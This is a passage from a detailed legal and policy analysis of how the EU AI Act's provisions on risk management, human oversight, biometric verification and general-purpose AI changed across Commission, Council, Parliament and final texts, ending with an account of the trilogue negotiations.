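The change to the data quality requirement also began with France. It added "to the best extent possible" to the rule that data sets be free of errors and complete, arguing that no data set ever fully is. The general approach and the final Act both kept this qualification, and the Act also requires only that data be "sufficiently representative".

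### Article 9 in four versions

Parliament rewrote Article 9 separately. The table compares Parliament's June 2023 position with the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach and the final Act.

| Point | Proposal, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable risks | Known and foreseeable risks "most likely to occur" to health, safety and fundamental rights | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law or the environment | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
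| Foreseeable misuse | Included | Removed | Included | Included in the estimation and evaluation of risks |
| Limit to risks the provider can reasonably reduce by design or information | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reduction of risk through design | "As far as possible" | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "As far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | Acceptable in intended use and foreseeable misuse; provider informs users | Acceptable | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" in intended use and foreseeable misuse; provider informs users and gives its reasons | Acceptable |
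| Purpose of testing | To choose measures and to check performance and compliance | To check performance and compliance; may include real-world tests | As in the proposal, and to weigh measures against the system's benefits | As in the proposal; may include real-world tests |

The Act describes the risks to identify with the European Parliament's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" instead of the Council's "most likely to occur". It uses the Council's shorter list, which Estonia had suggested in 2021, and leaves out the Parliament's references to democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It also restores the reference to misuse, in almost the same words as the Commission's proposal. The Council kept its limit to risks that providers can reasonably reduce. France drafted that sentence in January 2022, and the only change is that it now applies to the whole article instead of one paragraph.

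Parliament, which wanted a stricter law on many other points, replaced "as far as possible" with the standard of technical feasibility. The Council had kept the Commission's phrase. The final text follows the Council's shorter wording on remaining risk. Article 9 no longer requires providers to tell users which risks remain, although the instructions for use must still describe foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. The final text also restored the Commission's purposes for testing and kept the Council's permission for tests in real-world conditions. All four versions require testing before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.

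The compromise on misuse left an ambiguity. In the final text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, paragraph 2 requires the provider to identify the risks of intended use under point (a), and to estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse under point (b). Point (d) requires measures "to address the risks identified pursuant to point (a)". Read literally, these points require a provider to evaluate the risks of misuse but not to address them. However, paragraph 5 requires the provider to reduce the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, including those of misuse.

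The broader reading is more plausible, since there would be little point in evaluating a risk that nobody had to address. *Risk, reasonableness, and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a later legal analysis, also treats the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse. Under Recital 65, however, dealing with foreseeable misuse "should not require specific additional training" of the system. Recitals do not create duties of their own, but they guide interpretation, so a provider could cite this one to defend relying on warnings or access controls.

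### A CV-screening tool under the four texts

An invented example shows what these differences mean in practice. A company sells a tool that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and has trained it on past hiring decisions. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk under the proposal. The company knows of four dangers:

- **Career breaks:** the tool often gives lower scores to women who have taken time off to raise children.
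- **Foreign diplomas:** in rare cases it may misread a foreign diploma and reject every applicant who holds one.
- **Dismissals:** a hospital may use the rankings to choose which of its current nurses to dismiss, although the company sells the tool only for recruitment.
- **Market-wide exclusion:** if most hospitals in a region use the tool, an applicant it misjudges may be unable to find a job there at all.

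Under the 2021 proposal, the company has to consider all four if they are foreseeable. It has to reduce the bias against career breaks and the errors with diplomas as far as possible through design, for example by retraining the tool. It then adds controls, such as sending uncertain cases to a human recruiter, and after that provides hospitals with information and training. The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable even if a hospital misuses the tool for dismissals, and it must tell hospitals what risk remains. Before sale, it tests the tool against its own thresholds. None of the four texts sets a figure, so the company might require that rejection rates for equally qualified applicants with and without career breaks differ by no more than two percentage points.

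The general approach requires the same effort on career breaks but much less on the other risks. The company could argue that errors with foreign diplomas are not among the risks "most likely to occur", however serious they would be for the people affected. It would not have to consider dismissals under Article 9. It could also leave out market-wide exclusion, because the design of its tool and the information it supplies can do little to change what other hospitals buy.

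Parliament's text restores the diplomas and dismissals. It also gives the company more reason to consider market-wide exclusion by including equal access and opportunities among the fundamental rights at stake. The company reduces risks as far as technically feasible and, where relevant, involves outsiders, perhaps a nurses' union. It weighs its safety measures against the tool's benefits and tells hospitals which risks remain and why it considers them acceptable.

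Under the final Act, the company must address career breaks and foreign diplomas as far as technically feasible. It must also evaluate the danger of dismissals and probably has to act against it, for example with a clear warning or a restriction on whose files a hospital can upload. The article probably does not cover market-wide exclusion, for the same reason as under the general approach.

Schuett concludes that under the proposal, a provider that cannot reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level must stop developing and deploying the system. With the requirement limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, other risks may be excluded before anyone assesses whether they are acceptable. Read literally, the limit would mean that the risks providers control least never prevent them from selling a system.

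A court might read the sentence more narrowly. Supplying information counts as mitigating risk, and a provider can warn customers about almost any danger, so there may be few risks it cannot mitigate. The Act also aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. No court has had to decide the question, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet.

### How much safety work is enough

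Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, defend limits based on reasonableness. They argue that "as far as possible" gives providers no usable stopping point, even though it sounds strict, because a developer can always add one more safeguard. The Commission took the phrase from the EU's medical devices regulation, which defines it to mean reducing a risk as far as possible without worsening the balance between a device's benefits and its risks. Article 9 of the AI Act omits that definition.

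The Commission had already tried a strict interpretation for medical devices. In 2010 it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standards body later clarified that in Europe there was no "room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices then reported being unsure where risk reduction should end. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic calculations in a separate document. In practice, certifiers accepted state-of-the-art measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino fear the same outcome for AI, where large companies' current practice could become the benchmark and loosen under commercial pressure.

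One proposal is to use the approach that courts take in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution costs, and how far the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars nearly useless. This approach can also be stricter than requiring providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". A provider that has done everything it could to reduce a system's risks might still have to keep it off the market, because the system's benefits do not justify the remaining risks.

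EU risk policy follows the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a new technology's dangers are uncertain. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that reasonableness is compatible with this principle if the law gives safety more weight than cost. One established standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", does this by excusing a provider from a precaution only when its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

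Suppose an extra check on the CV-screening tool would cost €100,000 and prevent harm valued at €40,000. Weighing cost and benefit equally would let the company skip the check. If a cost were "grossly disproportionate" only when it exceeded three times the benefit, the company would have to run the check, because the cost is only two and a half times the benefit. Some regulators raise this multiple as the risk becomes more serious. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI, which poses some improbable but grave risks. They also suggest that the Council's focus on the risks "most likely to occur" was too narrow.

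The main objection is that providers would decide for themselves how much safety is enough and, when in doubt, choose the cheaper option. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this a strong objection. Harm to fundamental rights has no market price, and engineers have no particular authority to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate. A demand to reduce risk "as far as possible" at least signals that cost is no excuse. In 2021, some governments had raised a related concern about vague wording. Portugal asked what "acceptable" meant in Article 9, and warned that the word "appropriate" in the article on data would let each provider decide for itself.

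Fraser and Bello y Villarino answer that regulators should issue guidance and that affected groups should have a say. They preferred Parliament's version partly because it provided for both. The final Act kept the phrase "technically feasible" but dropped the duty to give users reasons for accepting a risk. Parliament had also written the involvement of experts and outside stakeholders into Article 9, but the final Act only recommends it, in Recital 65. The objection is therefore stronger against the final Act than against Parliament's version.

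The replacement of "as far as possible" probably matters less than it seems. An expensive safeguard can be technically feasible, so the new phrase does not by itself let a provider omit one because of its cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that it would have that effect only in combination with other references to reasonableness. Parliament had proposed several, including "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and the weighing of measures against benefits, but the negotiators removed those two. They kept the Council's limit to risks that a provider can "reasonably" reduce, which gives a provider a better argument about cost than the feasibility standard does. A provider that assesses its own system without an outside body is also the first to decide whether that argument succeeds.

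## Human oversight and the interests of police and border authorities

Article 9 requires the provider to reduce a high-risk system's risks. Article 14 requires human oversight so that a person can catch the errors that remain once the system is in use. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand it, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A recruiter using the CV-screening tool, for example, should be able to notice that it scores women with career breaks too low, move an applicant back up the list, and switch the tool off.

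*Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the Commission's "human-centric" approach to its 2020 White Paper and an earlier strategy on AI, both of which predate the proposal.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it. Either way, the provider only has to make oversight possible, not show that recruiters actually notice errors. A warning in the manual might satisfy the part of the article about automation bias. Whether someone capable oversees the system depends on the organisation using it, which the Commission and the Council called the "user" and the final Act calls the "deployer".

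### Article 14 in four versions

Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows the three institutions' texts side by side in a table, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the final wording. The table also covers the separate article on deployers' duties, because the negotiators divided human oversight between the two articles.

| Point | Proposal, 2021 | General approach, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
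|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the overseer must be able to understand the system | "Fully" | No adverb | "Sufficiently" | "Properly" |
| How far oversight must go | As appropriate to the circumstances | As appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances | In proportion to the system's risks | As appropriate and proportionate; measures must match risk, autonomy and context |
| Overseer's competence and authority | In a recital only | User must assign people with competence, training and authority | Overseers need AI literacy, support and authority; deployer must ensure they are competent and trained | Deployer must assign people with competence, training, authority and support |
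| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar | Stop button or similar | Must halt in a safe state, unless interference would increase risks or harm performance | Must halt in a safe state |
| Biometric identification | Two people verify | Two people verify separately; exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses | Two people with competence, training and authority verify | Two such people verify separately; same exception as the Council's |

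In its redraft of January 2022, France removed "fully" and added "and proportionate". It explained in the note it sent through the Council of the European Union that it wanted requirements that were "not too excessive, depending on the circumstances". Parliament did not defend the Commission's word either. As with the requirement that data be "free of errors", no provider could have met the original standard, because even the developers of a large neural network do not fully understand it. An authority can still check whether an overseer "properly" understands a system, for example whether the overseer of a face recognition system knows that it does worse on blurred images. But the final Act, like Parliament's text, refers only to the system's "relevant" capacities and limits, and the provider is the first to judge which ones are relevant.

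The same French note stated that the technical requirements for oversight fall on the provider, and left the user's role to a later redraft of Article 29. This division helped produce a stricter rule for users. The Commission had mentioned the overseer's "competence, training and authority" only in a recital. The Council turned the phrase into an obligation on users, and Parliament added that overseers need support. Article 26 of the Act contains both.

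Authority may be the hardest of these to secure. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a compliance guide, gives the example of an overseer whose manager reviews every override as an exception. That person may have the formal power to overrule the system but good reason not to use it. The Act also has a general duty on AI literacy, which negotiators revisited in 2026.

### The two-person rule and its exception

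Remote biometric identification usually works by comparing faces with a database. A wrong match can lead the police to stop or arrest the wrong person. The proposal therefore prohibited anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people had verified and confirmed it, a rule officials call the four-eyes principle.

The proposal did not exempt the police from the two-person rule. In January 2022 France inserted the word "separately", so that the second person would have to make their own check. It then invited justice and home affairs officials to a special meeting of the working party on 7 April. The note for that meeting, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), lists the two-person rule among the provisions that directly affect their field. France explained in the note that the person operating the system could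 be one of the two, but it still proposed no exception for the police. It did loosen other rules for them in the same note, for instance by allowing them in urgent cases to start using a system that had not gone through the normal assessment and ask for authorisation afterwards.

The second compromise text, which Czechia issued in July 2022, still had no exception. Italy reproduced the paragraph in its comments on that draft and suggested no change to it (Council of the European Union, *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2022).

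Germany objected in the round of written comments that closed on 2 September. Its security authorities feared that the rule would cover existing procedures in which only one officer acts for the authority, and that the cost of compliance would be disproportionate. In a separate paper, Germany proposed different rules for public administration, especially police and migration authorities.

The exception to the two-person requirement appeared soon afterwards. On 19 October the Czech presidency said in a note to the other delegations in the Council of the European Union that its fourth text would "extend the exception" to law enforcement and immigration authorities. The third text, from September, must therefore have contained a narrower exception, presumably for border control, asylum or both. The October wording lifts the requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control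 or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reported the extension at the time.

The sequence suggests that Germany was a source of the change, and the exception is based on the same idea of disproportion as the German complaint. But Germany may not have been the only source. The Czech presidency also drew on bilateral contacts with governments, and it may have wanted the exception itself. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems* summarises an investigation that names France as the main force behind exemptions for police and border agencies and lists Czechia among the other countries involved.

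If that investigation is right, France's restraint on this paragraph is puzzling. France had the drafting role, a meeting full of interior ministry officials, and the provision on the agenda, yet it made the rule slightly stricter. Kleine's theory would predict restraint from a presidency with a stake in the matter, but France did not show the same restraint on other police provisions. Perhaps the two-person rule did not bother French police very much. Germany's position is also complicated, because it questioned the rule in the same comments in which it called for EU law to rule out real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces.

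The exception was one of several that Czechia wrote for the police that autumn. According to the Council of the European Union, the September draft let police test systems in real-world conditions without the informed consent of the people involved, and protected their sensitive operational data in six articles. The October draft exempted high-risk police and migration systems from registration in the EU's database. When ambassadors in the Council passed the final version to ministers, their cover note referred to an "appropriate level of flexibility" for law enforcement but did not mention the two-person rule.

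### What became of the rule in the December 2023 deal

Parliament's position of June 2023 had no exception, and it required both verifiers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The negotiators postponed resolving this difference. In July 2023 the Council of the European Union (2023) told delegations that some provisionally agreed passages would need adjusting once the two sides settled larger questions, including exceptions for law enforcement. Before the fourth trilogue, the Council of the European Union (2023) set aside the high-risk uses related to biometrics and policing so that negotiators could discuss them together with the bans in Article 5.

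This tied police use of high-risk systems to the most contested subject in the law. In November, leading members of Parliament made a counter-proposal on the whole law enforcement chapter, according to Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December ‘trilogue’*. On 8 December, after 32 hours of talks, Parliament still wanted to ban police from using remote biometric identification, while the Council wanted more freedom, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* reported. The deal allowed police to use remote biometric identification in public spaces under certain conditions. In return, Parliament obtained bans on some kinds of biometric categorisation and on using online images to build facial recognition databases, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics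 use after marathon negotiation*.

The two-person rule was a small item in this exchange. Its final text includes the Council's "separately" and its exception, almost word for word from October 2022, along with Parliament's demand for competence, training and authority. Because the negotiators settled the police provisions together, it is hard to tell what Parliament received for accepting the exception, or whether it opposed it at all.

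The exception applies only where national or EU law treats the requirement as disproportionate, and the Act sets no test for that. Two neighbouring countries could therefore treat the same kind of match differently. The authorities that can be exempted are the ones with the power to arrest people or refuse them entry, while other users, such as stadium operators, must follow the rule in full if data protection law lets them identify people in this way at all.

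The Act still gives some protection to people subject to remote biometric identification. It forbids the police to take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, so at least one person must be involved in the decision. Article 26 also requires the people who oversee the system to be competent and trained.

Even where the two-person rule applies in full, it demands less than it seems to. The accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from different organisations, and one of them can be the system's operator. The check "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays", and it may be enough for the system's logs to record each verification automatically, so when staff are busy, verification could consist of two people clicking a button.

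### Whether human overseers catch errors

Experiments give little reason to assume that people will notice when a system is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

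Discrimination is no easier for human overseers to catch. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. The result is directly relevant to the CV-screening tool, because a recruiter sees one applicant at a time and a bias against career breaks shows up only across many applicants.

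*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White et al., 2015) tested people on a task from passport fraud screening. The software picked out similar faces from a database, and participants had to decide whether any of them showed the applicant. Students made errors more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than the students, but specially trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

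These are experiments, and a detective with other evidence about a suspect may do better than someone who has only photographs. The software has also improved since 2015, so it probably proposes fewer wrong matches, though the remaining ones may be closer lookalikes and harder to reject. Still, the findings suggest that replacing "fully understand" with "properly understand" matters little, since even experienced radiologists followed bad advice. The training requirement seems more promising, provided that it means training in the task itself, since routine use of the software did not help the passport officers.

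To illustrate what the second person adds, suppose a police force receives 1,000 suggested matches in a year, 100 of them wrong, and an officer who checks a wrong match confirms it one time in five.

- **One officer:** 20 wrong matches get through.
- **Two officers who judge independently:** 4 get through.
- **Two officers, where the second simply adopts the first one's verdict half the time:** 12 get through.

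France's word "separately" accounts for the difference between the last two cases, so it improved the rule. Actual results would probably be worse than the second case even with separate checks, because a close lookalike tends to fool both officers.

Besides taking staff time, the second check loses some correct matches. If each officer wrongly rejects one in ten of the 900 correct matches, one officer confirms 810 of them and two confirm 729. A police force could reasonably object to losing 81 genuine leads. The objection is strong in an urgent search for a missing child, but much weaker in a search of old video footage, when a second officer can look at the match the next morning. The Council's exception does not distinguish between these cases. National legislatures still can, and they have some time, since Article 14 will apply to biometric systems only from 2 December 2027.

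## General-purpose AI under three presidencies, 2021 to 2022

The Commission's proposal included Articles 9 and 14, so the presidencies only had to reword them, but it had no article on general-purpose AI. Slovenia, France and Czechia each wrote rules on general-purpose AI between November 2021 and September 2022. Their drafts differ on whether the company that develops such a system or the company that builds it into a product should make it safe.

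### The intended-purpose problem

The proposal defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Both the high-risk classification and the content of the safety requirements depend on this purpose. In autumn 2021, Belgium touched on a difficulty with this approach when it warned, in the Council of the EU's *Consolidated table of comments* (2021), that AI systems "can be repurposed for various uses", each with its own peculiarities.

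Suppose a company trains a language model and sells access to two customers. One uses it to build a CV-screening tool for hospitals, and the other uses it to build a tool that writes product descriptions for a clothing shop. The first tool is high-risk and the second carries no safety duties, although both use the same model.

If the law applied the high-risk requirements to the model itself, the developer would not know how to meet them:

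- **Risks (Article 9):** in the hospital tool, the main danger is a low score for women with career breaks. In the shop's tool, it may be a wrong washing instruction.
- **Data (Article 10):** the training data must be representative, but it is unclear whether that means representative of nurses or of clothes.
- **Accuracy (Article 15):** the maker of the CV tool can set a limit on the gap in rejection rates between two groups of applicants. The model on its own does not reject anyone.

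The maker of the CV tool, by contrast, knows the tool's purpose but did not choose the training data, may never see them, and often cannot retrain the model. It can test the finished tool for bias and correct some of the results, but it cannot document data that only the developer holds. Each company therefore has only part of the knowledge that the requirements assume.

### Slovenia: no purpose, no duties

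Slovenia addressed general-purpose AI in a new Article 52a, part of the compromise text it circulated in the Council of the EU on 29 November 2021. The accompanying Recital 70a describes general-purpose systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and states that they have no intended purpose in the legal sense. Selling or using one would therefore not, by itself, bring it under the Act. The exclusion covered developers of any size, whether or not they released their systems as open source.

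The duties fell on whichever company gave the system a purpose. A company that sold a general-purpose system under its own name for a regulated use, or integrated it into a regulated product, became the provider even if it did not change the system. The maker of the CV tool would therefore have had to meet every high-risk requirement, while the model's developer would have had to meet none. The recital, which was not legally binding, added that developers "should cooperate, as appropriate".

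Article 52a did little to narrow the Commission's proposal. The proposal did not clearly cover systems without a specific purpose, and a developer that marketed its own model for recruitment would probably have counted as a provider under either version. The article mainly gave certainty to developers that did not market their models for a specific purpose.

Oddly, Slovenia added this article even though it had put off most of Articles 8 to 22. It linked the addition to its changes in the first seven articles but did not name any government that had asked for the exclusion. Whatever the reason, the text now addressed general-purpose AI, and other governments could comment on it.

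### France: every possible high-risk purpose

Many of them did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper by a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology. The French presidency then reversed the Slovenian approach. Its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added a definition and Articles 4a to 4c. The working party discussed the draft on 17 May, as Agence Europe reported.

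Article 4b applied to general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them. Because these systems had no specific intended purpose, France added a rule that developers should read any mention of the intended purpose in the requirements as referring to the system's possible high-risk uses. The developer of a language model would have had to consider recruitment, exam scoring and every other listed high-risk use that the model could serve, even if its only customer were a clothing shop.

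France did not apply all the high-risk requirements. It selected these:

- risk management (Article 9);
- data quality and data governance (Article 10);
- technical documentation (Article 11), which the developer had to keep available to authorities for ten years;
- instructions for use with a prescribed content (parts of Article 13);
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

The list leaves out automatic logs and human oversight. France gave no reason, but both depend heavily on the finished product. For example, a developer cannot design a stop button for a CV tool that does not exist yet. Developers would have assessed their own compliance without an outside body or the usual check of their quality management systems. They would also have had to monitor their systems after sale and give companies building on those systems the information needed to comply.

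France had already limited Article 9 to likely risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, so a duty to cover "every possible high-risk use" would have been less demanding than it sounds. Those limits would have mattered even more for a general-purpose model than for a CV tool, because the model's developer could have argued that much of the risk in recruitment comes from its customers' decisions. The limits would have made the duty more manageable but also less protective.

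The definition also had gaps. It covered systems that the provider *intends* to perform generally applicable functions, so the developer of a powerful model could try to avoid it by declaring a narrow purpose. Slovenia's recital and the Future of Life Institute's proposal referred instead to what a system is *able* to do. The definition set no threshold of size or capability, so it covered even a modest speech recogniser.

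The definition expressly included open-source software. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can test and document it before release, but afterwards usually cannot see who uses it or recall copies. Monitoring and correction would therefore have been much harder for such a developer than for a company that sells access through its own servers.

France also exempted two groups from Article 4b. The first was micro, small and medium-sized companies, which the EU defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. This spared small developers, but a small company that built on their models bore the full burden of compliance.

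The second group was developers that explicitly excluded high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A developer that noticed "statistically significant trends" of misuse had to act to prevent more of it.

The scope of this exception would have depended on how strictly authorities read it. Read literally, it would have let hardly any developer rely on an exclusion, because almost any capable model may be misused. If authorities had required evidence about particular customers, one sentence in the terms of use might have released a developer from Article 4b until complaints arrived. The maker of the CV tool would then have had to choose another model or breach the developer's terms.

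In its progress report, sent to the ambassadors in the Council of the EU on 16 May, France justified the change as a fair distribution of responsibilities along the value chain. The report lists five issues for further discussion. General-purpose AI is not among them, although the working party did not discuss the new articles until 17 May.

### Czechia: duties to be written later

The Czech presidency did not open a broad debate on general-purpose AI either. In its policy paper of July 2022, it asked governments about the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and national security. In September it rewrote the articles on general-purpose AI, drawing on governments' written comments.

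In the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), dated 23 September, Czechia kept the French structure, the rule on possible high-risk uses and the exceptions, but removed the list of directly applicable requirements. General-purpose systems would have to meet the high-risk requirements only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a secondary law that would "specify and adapt" the requirements to such systems. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt it.

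| Point | Slovenia, November 2021 | France, May 2022 | Czechia, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a general-purpose system | None | Its possible high-risk uses | Its possible high-risk uses |
| Requirements for the system itself | None | Articles 9, 10, 11 and 15, parts of 13 | The whole high-risk chapter (Articles 8 to 15), as adapted by the Commission |
| Start | None | With the rest of the Act | When the implementing act applies |
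| Open-source systems | Excluded, like all others | Covered | Covered |
| Exempt developers | All | Small and medium-sized companies; those that exclude high-risk uses | The same, except small companies linked to larger ones |

The Czech version formally covered more than the French one, because the whole chapter includes logs and human oversight, but its content was still unknown. The Commission could have adapted a requirement until little of it remained, or written a stricter and more suitable one than national officials could have produced in a few weeks. If the Council's version had become law in August 2024, as the final Act did, the deadline for the implementing act would have been February 2026. If the Commission had missed it, general-purpose systems would have had no high-risk requirements to meet in the meantime.

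In its explanation, the Czech presidency described the change as a way to tailor the requirements "based on a detailed impact assessment". Article 4b required the Commission to consider technical feasibility and developments in the market and technology, but did not require it to carry out such an assessment.

An implementing act also gives member states more say than Parliament, because a committee of their representatives votes on the Commission's draft and Parliament has no vote. In 2021 the Netherlands had asked for implementing acts elsewhere in the law to give governments more influence over updates to the list of high-risk uses. The Czech solution therefore postponed the technical question while preserving governments' influence over it.

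The Czech presidency tightened the text with some smaller edits. Developers now had to exclude "all" high-risk uses to qualify for the exception. France had written "any", which a developer might have read as permission to exclude just one. Developers also had to act against misuse without waiting for a statistically significant trend, though only with measures proportionate to the scale and seriousness of the misuse. A large company could no longer avoid the duties by offering its model through a small partner company.

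In the Council of the EU's *BE comments on 2nd part of 3rd compromise proposal* (2022), Belgium supported Danish proposals to enter general-purpose systems in the EU's public database of high-risk systems. The September text allowed the Commission to specify what information developers must share with other companies, and Belgium wanted to require the Commission to do this within 18 months.

### Developer or final provider

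A dispute about which company could actually reduce the risks lay behind the drafting. The Future of Life Institute argued that the developer could, because a flaw in one model reaches every product built on it. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system, and the institute warned that such a bias could spread into news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before anyone noticed. If 200 companies build on the model, each would have to search for the same flaw, and any that missed it would pass it on.

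The institute also cited ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, which said that smaller companies would carry full responsibility for any damage but have no proper means of redress against the developer they depended on. Both organisations thought that leaving developers out could push small European firms away from the best models. Axel Voss, a German conservative in Parliament, had already suggested covering general-purpose systems by default.

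The institute wanted to go further than France by having an outside body assess every general-purpose system before sale. But it accepted that developers cannot foresee every use, and asked them to meet Article 15 in full and the other high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible".

The opposing camp held that risk comes from how a system is used, so the law should regulate the final application. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), an informal position paper, objected that developers may know little about how customers use their systems, which would make continuous risk management "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The paper went to officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission, according to Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules*. It criticises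 the articles as they stood before the Czech rewrite of 23 September, but it dates from October, so it is unlikely to have prompted that rewrite. However, the U.S. Government had sent similar feedback to EU lawmakers in March.

European industry largely agreed with the American government. BusinessEurope (2022), which represents employers' federations, objected that covering general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made the same objection in its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022). Bitkom proposed guaranteeing cooperation along the value chain instead, so that final providers could comply.

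The American objection is convincing for risk management, as the example of the two products shows. It is much weaker for training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity, which the developer controls whatever product the model is used in. France's list partly followed this division by leaving out logs and human oversight, but it still included risk management, the requirement that suits a model least. It might have been better to keep the duties on data and security with the developer and limit the developer's risk management to flaws it can test for without knowing the customer.

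Regulating only the final application also requires that its provider can get information from the developer, as Bitkom recognised in its proposal. The American paper's recommendations would have made this harder. It recommended deleting the cooperation duty if that duty forced developers to reveal trade secrets, and compensating developers for any disclosure. To avoid this conflict, Belgium proposed that the developer assess and register its system, with only authorities seeing the sensitive details. Other companies could then rely on the database entry without repeating the whole assessment.

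### Agreement days before ChatGPT

The ambassadors approved the Council's text on 18 November 2022 (Table.Media, *AI Act still about details*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and on 6 December ministers adopted the text unchanged as the Council's general approach. Germany added a statement that asked for improvements on "certain aspects" but did not mention general-purpose AI (Council of the EU, *Statement by Germany*, 2022). The general approach kept the Czech mechanism from September, according to *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, a notice by the think tank Open Future.

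The three presidencies had written their rules for general-purpose AI before most of the public had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. Their definitions already included question answering, one of ChatGPT's functions, but even the French and Czech drafts treated general-purpose AI as a component of high-risk products. Writing extremist propaganda with a chatbot was not a use on the high-risk list, and the developer's duties under Article 4b did not cover that danger, although the Future of Life Institute had raised the problem of extremist content in May. Parliament had not yet settled its position, and in 2023 it wrote a separate article on foundation models.

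## How trilogues work, and how they settled which systems count as high-risk

By June 2023 the Council and Parliament each had a complete version of the AI Act, and negotiators spent the next six months merging the two into one law in trilogues. Officials settled most of the wording and left the hardest disputes to the politicians. One of those disputes was over which systems would count as high-risk, and therefore which would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

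### From two mandates to one text

Each side enters a trilogue with a mandate, its own agreed version of the law. The presidency speaks for the Council, Parliament sends the rapporteurs, the shadow rapporteurs and the committee chairs, and the Commission sends a commissioner or senior officials. Parliament used to give its negotiators more freedom. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), the team did not originally include the shadow rapporteurs or have to report back to the committees.

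The negotiators work from a table called the four-column document. The first three columns contain the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position and the Council's position, divided into numbered rows so that matching passages appear side by side. The negotiators add agreed text to the fourth column as the talks go on. The AI Act's table had more than 900 rows. Officials marked a row green once they had agreed on it, yellow if Parliament still wanted a final check, and red if it needed a political decision.

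Officials agree on most rows of the negotiating document in technical meetings. There were 20 such meetings on the AI Act between 18 July and 24 November 2023, according to the Spanish presidency's notes to the ambassadors, which the Council of the European Union has since released. When a compromise goes beyond the Council's mandate, the presidency asks the ambassadors in Coreper for "flexibility". Spain did this at five Coreper meetings between July and December, after consulting national officials in the working party.

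In the political trilogues, negotiators confirm the green rows in bulk and bargain over the red ones. The AI Act had five of these meetings. The table is based on the presidency's notes, with details of the July meeting from the law firm DLA Piper (2023).

| Trilogue, 2023 | What the negotiators closed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Nothing; they set out priorities and put officials to work | The whole text |
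| 18 July | Duties of providers and users, certification bodies, technical standards, most measures to support innovation | The more controversial parts |
| 2–3 October | Articles 8 to 12, including risk management and data quality; most rules on enforcement | High-risk classification, the list of high-risk uses, the law's scope |
| 24 October | High-risk classification | General-purpose models, governance, bans, police exceptions |
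| 6–8 December | All remaining political issues | Recitals and legal checks |

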